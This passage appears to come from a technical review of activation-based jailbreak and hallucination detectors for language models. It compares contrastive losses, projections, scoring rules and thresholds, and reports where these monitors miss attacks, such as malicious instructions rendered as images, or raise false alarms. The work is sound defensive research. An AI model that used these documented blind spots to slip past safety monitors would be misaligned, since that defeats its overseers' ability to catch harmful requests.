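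Their explanation is that few tokens carry information about safety, so averaging across the prompt dilutes it. This is plausible, especially since an image can take up hundreds of tokens. But the comparison somewhat favours the last token, because all three versions used layers 14 to 16, which were selected by ranking layers on last-token activations. Averaging might have worked better at other layers.

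Azov and colleagues ran a similar test on two models, with thresholds chosen to keep the FPR at or below 0.1% on validation data. On the test data, the results were:

| Model and input | FPR, last token | FPR, average | Attacks missed, last token | Attacks missed, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, text | 6.0% | 85.7% | 23.2% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3.5, text | 0.5% | 83.0% | 34.3% | 13.6% |
| Gemma-3, images | 0.0% | 1.7% | 29.3% | 24.2% |
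| Phi-3.5, images | 10.7% | 40.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On text, averaging made the detector unusable. The harmless validation texts were nearly all exam questions, while the harmless test texts included hotel reviews and general instructions. An average over all tokens probably reflects such differences in format more strongly than the last token does. The drop in AUROC for RCS suggests that averaging worsens the ranking of prompts as well as shifting their scores.

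Averaging helped slightly on Gemma-3 with images, most notably on Astra, a set of malicious instructions that Azov and colleagues rendered as pictures of text. It caught 76% of the 140 Astra images, while the last-token version caught none. Perhaps the relevant information stayed in the image tokens and never reached the end of the prompt, although on Phi-3.5 the last-token version caught all 140.

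Both experiments cover attacks in the prompt, but hallucinations and lies appear in the reply, where the best token to read may be somewhere in the middle. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) classifies every token of an answer to find where a hallucination starts. In its test answers from SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, only 265 of 10,985 tokens mark such a start, and averaging over the answer would lose their positions.

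### The model's own activations or a separate encoder

A developer who has no access to the monitored model's activations can still use a separate encoder, a smaller model that turns a text or image into one vector. Hua and colleagues tested FLAVA and CLIP, two encoders that handle both images and text. On their main benchmark, logistic regression on FLAVA's vectors had an AUROC of 0.617, far below RCS on LLaVA's activations. They conclude that access to the monitored model's internals is essential.

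The comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the detector changed along with the vectors. FLAVA's vectors were fed directly to a simple classifier, while LLaVA's activations first passed through a trained projection. The CLIP results show that the detector matters a lot even when the vectors stay the same. An existing method trained only on harmless inputs had an AUROC of 0.789 on CLIP's vectors. Hua and colleagues raised this to 0.915, without access to LLaVA, by adding a second copy trained on malicious inputs and comparing the two.

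Hua and colleagues made a fairer comparison on an easier benchmark, where they applied the same two scoring rules to both sets of vectors, with no projection. Both rules measured how far each input lay from harmless examples. One had an AUROC of 0.994 on LLaVA and 0.977 on FLAVA, and the other had 0.964 and 0.887. LLaVA's own activations did better under both rules, but by much less than on the main benchmark. The comparison still lacks an experiment that trains the same contrastive projection on both sets of vectors.

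Outside safety, *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports that activation probes clearly outperform text classifiers on queries with misleading wording. Its probes on Llama 3.1 8B predicted which capabilities a query requires. On 220 such queries, they were 79% accurate, compared with about 62% for classifiers using word counts, short phrases or E5 sentence embeddings.

Even when activations contain the answer, a signal that is easier to obtain, such as the model's output uncertainty, may predict it nearly as well. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested a probe for a language model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.033 higher than that of a predictor fitted to the model's output uncertainty, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141. The paper recommends this kind of paired comparison as the default test of whether activations are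 worth reading.

### Similar wording and truth

Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, makes a more general argument against using sentence encoders to detect hallucinations. Developers usually train these encoders with a contrastive loss that pulls related texts together, such as a question and its answer. Marín argues that the resulting vectors group texts by distributional similarity (shared vocabulary, topic and sentence structure), not by truth. "Canberra" and "Sydney" are equally natural answers to a question about Australia's capital, so an encoder will probably place them close together.

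Marín uses this idea to divide hallucinations into three types:

| Type | Position of the answer's vector | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The answer ignores a supplied document | Closer to the question than to the document | Detectable |
| The answer invents something foreign to the topic | Outside the region of plausible answers | Detectable |
| The answer gets a fact wrong in an otherwise normal reply | Among the correct answers | Not detectable from angles between vectors |

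Marín tested realistic errors by taking a non-expert's answers to 212 questions, given from memory, and pairing each false answer with a correct one of similar length. With four encoders, the correct answer was closer to the question in 69% to 78% of pairs (chance is 50%). On HaluEval, a benchmark whose false answers come from ChatGPT, it was closer in 88% to 97%. A detector can therefore look excellent on a benchmark because the false answers are unusually far from the true ones.

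The rate also depended on the kind of error. It was only 56.9% in fields where answers follow a fixed template, as explanations of programming commands do. It was 87.8% in fields such as science, where a wrong answer tends to use vocabulary from a neighbouring topic. For example, one false account of the gene-editing tool CRISPR described protein folding.

The hardest test of the third prediction is TruthfulQA, which pairs true answers with common misconceptions. Similarity to the question had an AUROC of 0.365, so the false answers tended to be closer to the question. A score based on the typical direction from question to correct answer reached 0.535, about chance, but logistic regression on the same vectors reached 0.731. Marín attributes the higher score to style, since the true answers are longer and more hedged. This explanation is reasonable, but it was not tested on answers matched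 for style, so some of the signal could still concern truth. Marín also offers no formal proof of the third prediction and no comparison with a language model's activations.

For contrastive detectors, the argument is mainly about the choice of positive pairs. An encoder trained to bring related texts together is not trained to separate a true statement naming Canberra from a false one naming Sydney. A loss that uses truth labels would make them a negative pair, but it can separate them only if the vectors fed into the projection retain the difference. Language-model activations seem more promising because Marks and Tegmark could separate simple true and false statements with a linear probe.

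### Why harmful prompts are easier for a sentence encoder

Sentence encoders do much better on harmful prompts. Qiu and Li fine-tuned all-mpnet-base-v2, which Marín also tested, for their prototype detector. The detector had an AUROC of 0.990 on WildJailbreak, which includes harmless prompts written to look like attacks, and about the same on WildGuardMix. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 9.1 to 18.0 percentage points across their four datasets.

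Part of the difference from Marín's results may come from this fine-tuning, since Marín left the encoders unchanged. The tasks also differ. Whether a request is harmful depends largely on its topic and purpose, which usually show in its wording, but a detector can't judge whether Sydney is the capital of Australia from the question and answer alone, so the encoder must already store that fact.

Qiu and Li's weaker result on BeaverTails fits this account, because you often can't tell from the topic alone whether an answer is safe. Replacing the prototypes with a trained classifier raised the AUROC only from 0.877 to 0.894, so the scoring rule explains little of the drop. Noisier labels could also contribute.

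A detector that relies on the words that make harmful prompts easy to recognise may work less well outside its training data. When Qiu and Li tested their prototype detector on other datasets, its false positive rate averaged 32.6%. A high score within one dataset is therefore not enough reason to prefer a sentence encoder.

A third option is to have another language model, an observer, process the monitored model's text and to read the observer's activations. Gupta and Buscaldi found that these could locate the start of a hallucination as well as or better than the generating model's own activations, even when the observer was smaller. Their generators had 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger models. Using an observer requires an extra pass over the text. Like the GLM probes that *AgentDecept* applied to Gemini transcripts, it can detect only what the text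 reveals.

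## Training the projection and the geometry it produces

Once a developer has the pairs and the activations, they still have to choose a loss and the small network to train with it. Contrastive losses differ mainly in when they stop moving two examples closer together or further apart, and in how much weight they give to the hardest comparisons.

### Margin losses

The earliest contrastive losses treat one pair at a time. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, give this version of the pairwise margin loss, where *d* is the distance between the two projected examples and *m* is a margin that the developer sets:

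- Positive pair: loss = *d*²/2
- Negative pair: loss = max(0, *m* − *d*)/2

Other versions square both terms or neither. With a margin of 1, a negative pair at distance 0.4 has a loss of 0.3. At distance 1.2 the loss is zero, so training no longer moves the pair. Positive pairs have no cut-off, so their loss reaches zero only when both examples land on the same point.

The triplet loss compares two distances from the same anchor, one to a positive and one to a negative:

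loss = max(0, *d*(anchor, positive) − *d*(anchor, negative) + *m*)

Suppose the margin is 0.2 and the positive is 0.5 from the anchor. A negative at 0.6 gives a loss of 0.1, and any negative at 0.7 or beyond gives zero. A request for a bomb recipe and a request for a phishing email can therefore stay 0.5 apart if the harmless prompts are at least 0.7 away, whereas the pairwise loss requires them to land on the same point. Most triplets soon reach zero loss and stop contributing to training, so the triplet loss depends heavily on a search for hard negatives.

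### The supervised contrastive loss

Khosla and colleagues' loss compares the anchor with the whole batch at once. It uses cosine similarity, *s*, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For an anchor with one positive, the loss is

loss = −log [ exp(*s*₊/τ) / Σ exp(*s*/τ) ]

Here *s*₊ is the similarity to the positive, and the sum runs over every example in the batch except the anchor. If the anchor has several positives, the loss is the average of this expression over them. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss concentrates on the most similar examples.

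Take an anchor with a positive at similarity 0.8, a hard negative at 0.6 and an easy negative at 0.1:

| | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, exp(0.8/τ) | 2,981 | 4.95 |
| Hard negative, exp(0.6/τ) | 403 | 3.32 |
| Easy negative, exp(0.1/τ) | 2.72 | 1.22 |
| Positive's share of the total | 0.880 | 0.522 |
| Loss | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Weight of the hard negative relative to the easy one | 148 | 2.7 |

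The examples are in the same positions in both columns, so the lower loss at τ = 0.1 doesn't mean a better projection. The temperature changes how the training push is divided among the negatives. Each negative's share is proportional to its exponential, so the hard negative receives 99% of the push at τ = 0.1 and 73% at τ = 0.5.

A low temperature therefore has some of the same effect as searching for hard negatives, but only among the examples in the batch. If the Python question never shares a batch with a harmful request about killing, changing the temperature will not separate them. Like that search, a low temperature also makes labelling errors more damaging, because almost all of the push can go to a mislabelled example.

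Another reason the loss is a poor guide to progress is that it can stay well above zero even when the arrangement is ideal. With two positives at similarity 1 and all negatives far away, each positive gets half of the total, so the loss stays near log 2, or 0.69.

### CoSENT

Qiu and Li fine-tuned their sentence encoder with CoSENT, a loss that compares pairs with other pairs:

loss = log [ 1 + Σ exp(λ(*s*₋ − *s*₊)) ]

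The sum covers every combination of a positive pair (similarity *s*₊) and a negative pair (similarity *s*₋). The scale λ corresponds to 1/τ. With one positive pair at 0.8, negative pairs at 0.6 and 0.1, and λ = 10, the loss is again 0.13. The CoSENT and supervised contrastive formulas are algebraically identical for a single anchor with a single positive.

They differ once a batch contains several anchors, because CoSENT also compares pairs that share no example. For instance, two phishing requests must be more similar to each other than a bomb request is to a bread recipe. A low loss therefore requires every same-class pair in the batch to be more similar than every mixed pair. Qiu and Li's batches held eight pairs, which allow at most 16 such comparisons.

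### The loss and network in RCS

The loss that Hua and colleagues use for RCS, their jailbreak detector, has two terms:

- Dataset clustering adds up the distances between examples from the same dataset. For examples from different datasets, it adds max(0, *m*₁ − *d*), so they stop moving apart at distance *m*₁.
- Safety separation is max(0, *m*₂ − *D*), where *D* is the distance between the average harmless example and the average harmful one.

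The total loss gives separation five times the weight of clustering. The safety labels affect the loss only through the average of the harmless examples and the average of the harmful ones, and separating these averages does not guarantee that the examples themselves are separated. For example, if harmless examples lie at 0 and 2 on a line and harmful ones at 1 and 9, the averages are 1 and 5. With a margin of 3, the separation loss is zero, although the harmful example at 1 lies between the two harmless ones.

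The clustering term can prevent this overlap in RCS because each of the six training datasets contains only one class, so separating the datasets also separates the classes. Three are harmless (Alpaca, MM-Vet and OpenAssistant) and three are harmful (AdvBench, DAN and part of JailbreakV-28K). But this also means that dataset identity predicts every label, and the loss trains the projection to preserve dataset identity. Most of the test prompts come from other datasets, so the test results are evidence that the projection learned more than dataset identity.

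The projection is a three-layer network that reduces 4,096 numbers to 256. It uses batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values, and dropout, which zeroes random values during training to limit overfitting. Hua and colleagues trained its roughly one million parameters on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful examples. That is about 500 parameters per example, compared with two for a linear probe on the same activations. They suspect that this high ratio explains why results vary between training runs.

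### How much the RCS projection helps

Hua and colleagues compared the trained projection with no projection and with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most and ignores the labels. They tried PCA with 32, 64, 128 and 256 dimensions. The table gives AUROC for two ways of scoring, one based on the nearest training examples and one on Gaussian clusters fitted to each dataset:

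| | LLaVA, nearest examples | LLaVA, clusters | InternVL3, nearest examples | InternVL3, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained projection | 0.977 | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.950 |
| Best PCA | 0.960 | 0.962 | 0.873 | 0.885 |
| No projection | 0.961 | 0.950 | 0.846 | 0.810 |

The projection outperformed the raw activations in all four cases, by between 0.016 and 0.140. The gains were larger for cluster scoring, which estimates the shape of each cluster poorly when there are thousands of dimensions and only a few hundred examples. Having fewer dimensions doesn't fully explain the gains, though. PCA with 256 dimensions, the same number as the trained projection, reached only 0.832 on InternVL3 with cluster scoring.

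Accuracy at a fixed threshold improved even more. With cluster scoring on InternVL3, the projection raised it from 50.6% to 88.7%, on a test set where guessing would give 50%. The raw activations still ranked prompts fairly well (AUROC 0.810), so the threshold caused much of their low accuracy.

In a separate set of runs on LLaVA, Hua and colleagues varied the weights of the two loss terms:

| Clustering weight | Separation weight | AUROC, nearest examples | AUROC, clusters |
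|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.969 | 0.988 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.934 | 0.972 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.933 | 0.974 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.892 | 0.924 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.880 | 0.906 |

When either term was removed, the trained projection scored lower than the raw activations, which scored 0.961 and 0.950 in the previous table. The two tables come from different runs, but the gaps are at least 0.026. Evidently, a projection can discard useful information as well as make it easier to detect.

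Hua and colleagues describe the method as robust to changes in the weights, which holds for cluster scoring. With nearest-example scoring, doubling or halving the separation weight made the projection perform worse than the raw activations, although these results varied a lot between runs. They chose the 1:5 ratio because it performed best, so if they compared ratios on the test data, the main results slightly overstate the method's performance.

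More importantly, the ablations don't include the same three-layer network trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss that logistic regression also minimises. PCA and the raw activations don't use labels to form the space, so the trained projection's advantage over them shows that labels help, but the advantage could be just as large with cross-entropy.

Qiu and Li's results have the same limitation. Contrastive fine-tuning improved the prototypes and raised the accuracy of a logistic classifier on their encoder by 3.75 to 12.59 percentage points. But they compared the fine-tuned encoder with the original, not with one fine-tuned on the same labels using cross-entropy.

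### Class collapse

One theoretical reason to expect the two losses to perform similarly is that they reach their minimum at the same arrangement of the training examples. Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) proved this for the supervised contrastive loss and cross-entropy in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*. In this arrangement, all the examples of a class collapse to one point, and the points for different classes are equally far apart, with their average at the origin. Two classes, such as harmful and harmless, sit at opposite points, three form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron.

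The proof assumes that:

- every class has the same number of examples;
- the network is flexible enough to place each training example anywhere;
- the space has at least one dimension fewer than the number of classes;
- the output vectors have a fixed length for the contrastive loss, or a maximum length for cross-entropy.

With two classes, the contrastive loss is lowest when each class maps to a single point and the two points are opposite each other. Every positive pair then has a cosine similarity of 1 and every negative pair has a similarity of −1, which are the highest and lowest possible values. This holds even if the classes are unbalanced. Three or more classes can't all be opposite one another, and the best arrangement for a single batch then depends on how many examples of each class it contains. Graf and colleagues therefore had to consider all possible batches together.

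Activation detectors can easily meet the flexibility assumption. RCS has 2,000 training examples, each with 4,096 numbers. With more dimensions than examples, even a linear projection can usually send every harmful example to one point and every harmless example to the opposite point. It could do the same with randomly assigned labels, so perfectly collapsed training data is no evidence that a projection detects harmfulness.

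Ending the last layer with a ReLU, a common design choice, does prevent full collapse. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so all the outputs have non-negative coordinates and no two can be more than a right angle apart. Graf and colleagues think this kept their image networks from reaching the ideal arrangement on a ten-class dataset. The effect would be largest with two classes, so the projection of a harmful-or-harmless detector shouldn't end with a ReLU.

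Full collapse also removes the benefit of using several prototypes per class, since a class's prototypes would all be at the same point. With one point per class, subtracting the squared distances again scores activations along a single direction, this time in the projected space.

The theorem compares two ways of training the same flexible network. It doesn't show that a contrastive detector is equivalent to a linear probe, which has no projection and so can't rearrange the examples. It also doesn't cover the RCS loss, which reaches zero when each dataset collapses to its own point, the datasets are at least *m*₁ apart, and the class averages are at least *m*₂ apart.

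### What the contrastive loss could still add

Detectors trained with losses that share an optimum can still transfer differently. The theorem describes only the training examples, and two projections that place those identically can place a new jailbreak differently. But the theorem does imply that for contrastive training to have an advantage, either it must follow a better optimization path to the same arrangement, or the developer must use a loss with a different optimum.

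**Training that stops early.** Graf and colleagues found that the choice of loss does affect the result for images. They trained the same network with each loss for 100,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The contrastive network had tighter classes and generalised better, but the gain was modest. With random cropping and flipping of the images, the three training methods they compared had test errors between 5.7% and 6.3% on CIFAR-10 and between 24.9% and 27.0% on CIFAR-100.

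In these experiments, the contrastive network came closer to full collapse than the cross-entropy network did. This is evidence against the idea that a contrastive projection transfers better because it keeps some of the variation within each class.

The two losses differed more when Graf and colleagues flipped some of the training labels at random and measured how long each network took to fit all of them. For cross-entropy, the time grew roughly in proportion to the share of flipped labels. For the contrastive loss it grew much faster, and on CIFAR-10 the network never fitted all the labels once more than 80% were corrupted. Their explanation is that a wrong label affects only one term of the cross-entropy loss but conflicts with many other examples in a contrastive batch.

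This resistance could help a jailbreak detector, since safety labels contain errors. It could also make the detector slower to learn correctly labelled exceptions. The Python question, for example, looks like a mislabelled harmful request because it resembles harmful requests but is labelled harmless. It is unclear whether either effect occurs in activation detectors, because a small projection on frozen activations may fit its data much faster than an image network trained from scratch.

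**The choice of pairs.** Careful pairing doesn't change the ideal arrangement for two classes. Even with full crossing, where positive pairs always span datasets and negative pairs never do, two opposite points, one for each class, still put every positive pair together and every negative pair as far apart as possible. Cross-entropy training also removes dataset identity from the training examples when it reaches this arrangement.

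Crossing changes the loss of imperfect projections by penalising those that group examples by dataset. It should therefore help most early in training, or when the projection is too small to fit every example. A very flexible projection can satisfy crossed pairs without learning anything general. It can learn one cue for harmful prompts in dataset A and another for those in dataset B, then map both to the same point. A linear or very small projection would therefore be a sensible first test of crossed pairs.

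**Structure within a class.** A developer can also choose a loss that doesn't collapse each class to a single point. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) treats collapse as a problem to prevent. Preventing it may benefit a detector, because features that distinguish bomb requests from phishing requests may help to place a new kind of attack.

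Qiu and Li tried to push clusters of harmful prompts apart, but this lowered the AUROC of their prototypes and brought the harmful and harmless classes closer together. On WildGuardMix, the silhouette score between the two classes fell from 0.91 to 0.47. A classifier trained on the same vectors lost only 0.009 of AUROC, about a third as much as the prototypes. The vectors still contained most of the information about harmfulness, but distances to prototypes reflected it less well. BeaverTails showed the same pattern. However, these tests used prompts from the training datasets, and the argument for keeping structure is mainly about new kinds of attack.

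Removing dataset clustering from RCS lowered its AUROC from 0.988 to 0.924 with cluster scoring, on a test set made up mostly of unfamiliar datasets. This may suggest that preserving structure within each class helps, but the drop could also come from losing all clustering, since no other term in the loss pulls examples together. A fairer test would replace clustering by dataset with clustering by class and keep everything else the same.

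### What theory predicts under distribution shift

Alvandi and Rezaei (2025), in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, derived an upper bound on a classifier's error when the data change after contrastive training. The classifier compares each input with the average vector of each class, much as a prototype detector does. The bound includes a penalty for how far the class averages move between the training data and the new data. If no average moves by more than ε, the penalty grows at most in proportion to ε. For output vectors of length 1 and a classification loss whose slope is at most 1, the penalty is at most 2ε, because each of the two averages being compared contributes up to ε.

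The penalty depends on the difference between the two classes' movements, so a shift that moves both by the same amount in the same direction adds no penalty. The bound uses class averages from the new data, so it describes a detector whose prototypes have been recomputed. A deployed detector keeps its old prototypes and threshold, so a shared shift can still raise its false-positive rate, as in the earlier example where a long document raised every score by three and tripled that rate.

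Alvandi and Rezaei measure how far the average of a class absent from training lies from the region spanned by the training classes' averages. In a fully collapsed two-class detector, that region is the line between two opposite points. A new kind of attack that lands away from the line counts as a large shift, even if it is equally far from both prototypes and the detector's score is close to zero.

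The theory also assumes self-supervised training, in which positive pairs are chosen without class labels. In *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025) provide a partial link to training with labels. They showed that self-supervised training and a version that uses labels to exclude same-class negatives produce similar representations of images when both start from the same weights and use the same batches. But their guarantee is looser when there are fewer classes. Ignoring sampling noise, the factor in their bound that depends on the number of classes is about 1,000 times larger for two classes than for 1,000, so the bound gives little assurance that the two methods would produce similar representations for a harmful-or-harmless detector.

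Even without these gaps, an upper bound for contrastive training couldn't show that it transfers better than cross-entropy. Showing this would require a matching result for cross-entropy, or an experiment that trains the same projection on the same activations with both losses. The theory suggests measuring how far each class average moves on new data in such an experiment, and whether the classes move together or separately.

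### Fine-tuning the model itself

Some defences use a contrastive loss to fine-tune the language model itself. Simko and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with a triplet loss that moves the activations of harmful exchanges away from their original positions and towards a shared average, while keeping those of harmless exchanges close to where they were. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of attacks that manipulate the model's input vectors fell from 29% to 5%. The method aims to stop the model from producing useful harmful answers, and it does not score or classify prompts. Because the fine-tuning changes the model's activations, a detector trained on the original model would need to be tested again and probably retrained.

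## Scoring new inputs and setting the threshold

Developers can use several rules to turn a projected activation into a score, and these rules are more similar than their formulas suggest. Setting the threshold is harder, because the false-positive rate on new data can be several times the rate measured on validation data.

### Four scoring rules

In each rule below, *z* is the projected vector, and a higher score means that the prompt is more likely to be harmful.

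A linear classifier computes a weighted sum, *w*·*z* + *b*, and usually converts it to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*t*)). Fitting the weights is a separate step after training the projection, and Qiu and Li set aside 36,000 labelled examples for it on three of their four datasets. The other three rules compare distances to the training examples, so they need no separate classifier.

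JDPI (Jailbreak Detection with Prototype Inference), Qiu and Li's detector, uses the nearest prototype. It divides the harmful examples into 4 to 12 clusters, does the same for the harmless ones, and takes the cluster centres as prototypes. It then finds the cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) from *z* to the nearest harmful prototype, *d*ₕ, and to the nearest harmless one, *d*₀:

score = exp(−*d*ₕ/T) / [exp(−*d*ₕ/T) + exp(−*d*₀/T)]

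This simplifies to σ((*d*₀ − *d*ₕ)/T), so only the difference between the distances matters. For the Python question, with its invented distances of 0.3 and 0.7, the score is 0.98 at T = 0.1, 0.69 at T = 0.5 and 0.55 at T = 2. Lowering the temperature T pushes scores toward 0 or 1, but doesn't change which of two prompts scores higher. A score of 0.98 therefore doesn't mean a 98% chance that the prompt is harmful, and the Python question is harmless.

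The other two rules come from *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, the RCS paper. K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD) scales *z* to length 1 and measures the distance to the 50th-nearest harmless training example, *r*₀, and to the 50th-nearest malicious one, *r*ₘ:

score = *r*₀ − *r*ₘ

Using the 50th neighbour instead of the nearest stops a few odd or mislabelled examples from deciding the result.

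Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection (MCD) fits a Gaussian cluster, with mean μ and covariance Σ, to each of the six training datasets. The Mahalanobis distance to a cluster is

*D* = √[(*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)]

This measures distance relative to the cluster's spread. If a cluster has a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a point 2 units from the centre is at distance 1 in the first case and 4 in the second. The MCD score is the distance to the nearest harmless cluster minus the distance to the nearest malicious one:

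score = *D*₀ − *D*ₘ

MCD estimates each cluster's covariance in 256 dimensions, but one training dataset has only 150 examples and another has 218. With so few examples, the estimated covariance has no inverse, so MCD blends it with a covariance that is equal in all directions. This standard method is called Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage.

Including the projection, the KCD rule adds only about 4% to the time LLaVA takes to process a prompt, and the MCD rule adds only about 5.5%.

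A figure in the RCS paper works through four inputs:

| Input | Distance to harmless | Distance to malicious | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1.5 | 3.5 | −2 |
| Harmless | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Malicious | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Malicious | 6 | 1 | 5 |

Any threshold between −2 and 3 classifies all four correctly.

### Why a score needs both classes

A threshold of 3 on the distance to the harmless examples would also separate these four inputs. But suppose a user asks an unfamiliar kind of harmless question, which lies 5 away from the harmless examples and 8 away from the malicious ones. A one-class detector, which uses only the harmless examples, flags it. A two-class detector does not, because the difference of distances is −3.

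To build *JailDAM*, Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o turn content policies into a list of unsafe concepts, such as phishing attempts. An image-and-text encoder measures how closely an input matches each concept. The researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the match scores of harmless inputs only. JailDAM treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of an attack.

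Hua and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 80% of MM-Vet, a general set of questions about images, and tested it on the rest of MM-Vet and on attacks. They then added medical image questions and text-only instructions, all harmless, to the test:

| Harmless test data | AUROC | Precision | Share of attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet only | 0.913 | 0.949 | 97.6% |
| MM-Vet, medical questions and text instructions | 0.706 | 0.569 | 94.5% |

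Precision, the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, would have fallen somewhat for almost any detector, because adding harmless inputs creates more chances for false alarms. AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio of harmless inputs to attacks, so its fall is better evidence that the detector was worse at telling the two apart on the new inputs. The average reconstruction error was 0.099 for MM-Vet, 0.158 for the attacks and 0.166 for the medical questions, so on average the medical questions scored as slightly more suspicious than the attacks.

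*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports excellent results for a one-class detector trained on about 40,000 harmless texts, using features based on nearest neighbours in three sentence encoders. On two hate-speech benchmarks, the detector's FPR was 2.0% and 3.5% when it caught 95% of the harmful texts, compared with 75.2% and 61.7% for the best existing method. However, the harmless test examples were held out from the same collection used for training, while the harmful ones were social media posts, so a detector could do well just by telling posts from instructions. The 95% threshold was also set using the test data, which a deployed detector wouldn't have. The result on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, is more relevant to unfamiliar harmless prompts. Ganguly and colleagues report 75% fewer over-refusals there than with traditional methods.

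Another, more general reason to doubt one-class scores is that distance from the training data does not measure whether an input belongs to a new class, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to pick out dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the classifier's training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats.

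Even when the activations contain the features needed for detection, a distance score has to weight them appropriately. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most useful components raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But choosing those components required examples of the new class, and the best choice for one new dataset made detection worse on others. Malicious training examples therefore show which directions matter for known attacks, but those directions may not matter for new ones.

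Adding a malicious class also reduced false alarms less than the JailDAM example might suggest, even though false alarms were the main argument for using both classes. When Hua and colleagues added a second copy of the autoencoder, trained on malicious inputs, the share of attacks caught on the RCS benchmark rose from 70.6% to 93.4% and the FPR fell only from 27.1% to 24.4%, both at the chosen thresholds.

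### The difference of distances as a likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio divides an input's probability among malicious prompts by its probability among harmless ones. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, flagging the inputs with the highest ratios catches the largest possible share of attacks for a given FPR. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) likewise argues for comparing two datasets instead of looking for inputs that are improbable under one. For example, a medical question may be rare among harmless prompts but even rarer among attacks, which gives it a low ratio.

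For Gaussian clusters, the squared Mahalanobis distance gives the log-likelihood up to a term for the cluster's size. With one cluster per class,

log [*p*(*z* | malicious) / *p*(*z* | harmless)] = ½(*D*₀² − *D*ₘ²) + ½(log|Σ₀| − log|Σₘ|)

The final term is zero if the two clusters have the same volume. For the figure's input at distances 4 and 1, the log ratio would then be ½(16 − 1) = 7.5, so the input is about 1,800 times more probable under the malicious cluster.

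If the clusters also have the same shape, the Mahalanobis rule with squared distances is a linear classifier, for the same reason that a detector with one prototype per class is. Logistic regression estimates the same log ratio directly, plus a constant that depends on the class proportions in the training data. So the distance rules can improve on a linear classifier mainly when the classes have different shapes or several clusters.

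Subtracting squared distances also cancels the contribution of directions in which the clusters don't differ. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, using a network trained on CIFAR-100 to recognise CIFAR-10 images as new. About 120 directions separated the two datasets, but the many others added similar distances to both and obscured the difference. Subtracting the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images raised AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811. This required no examples of the new images, so part of the benefit of a difference score doesn't depend on having malicious data.

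The advantage of subtraction can disappear once training has removed the irrelevant directions. For one pretrained image model, subtraction raised AUROC from 0.672 to 0.799. After Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the model to classify the known images, the plain distance reached 0.944 and the subtracted distance 0.931. The fine-tuning optimised classification accuracy, so this effect isn't specific to a contrastive loss. A good projection may similarly make the choice of scoring rule less important.

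### Where the approximation breaks

The likelihood argument applies to squared distances, but MCD subtracts plain ones. Hua and colleagues describe its score as monotonically related to the likelihood ratio, meaning that the two always rank inputs in the same order. A small example shows that they don't:

| Distance to harmless | Distance to malicious | MCD score | ½(*D*₀² − *D*ₘ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
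| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 8.5 |

MCD ranks the first input as more suspicious than the second, and the likelihood ratio reverses that order. When the clusters have equal volume, the two scores always have the same sign, so they classify inputs the same way at a threshold of zero. At any other threshold, their classifications can differ.

With plain distances, the contributions of irrelevant directions also no longer cancel. For example, if the informative directions give squared distances of 4 and 1, and irrelevant directions add 96 to both, the difference of squares stays at 3, but the difference of plain distances shrinks from 1 to about 0.15.

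KCD has a similar flaw. Its estimate of the likelihood ratio depends on the ratio of the two distances, *r*₀/*r*ₘ, but its score uses their difference, which can rank inputs in a different order. For example, distances of 0.2 and 0.1 have a larger ratio than 1.1 and 0.9 (2 versus about 1.2) but a smaller difference (0.1 versus 0.2).

Using squared distances, as the theory prescribes, might not improve detection. When an input is far from every cluster, squaring turns a small difference between distances into a large one, so the likelihood ratio gives its most extreme scores to the inputs least like the training data. Plain distances may be safer for those inputs, though Hua and colleagues don't compare the two versions in their ablations.

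The clusters may not be Gaussian either. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traced uneven results with Mahalanobis distance to large variations in the length of the feature vectors, which violate the Gaussian assumption. Scaling every vector to length 1, as RCS also does, consistently improved detection across 44 image models. Differences in cluster volume also matter more when each class has several clusters. The correction for volume then depends on which clusters are nearest to the input, so no single threshold can account for it.

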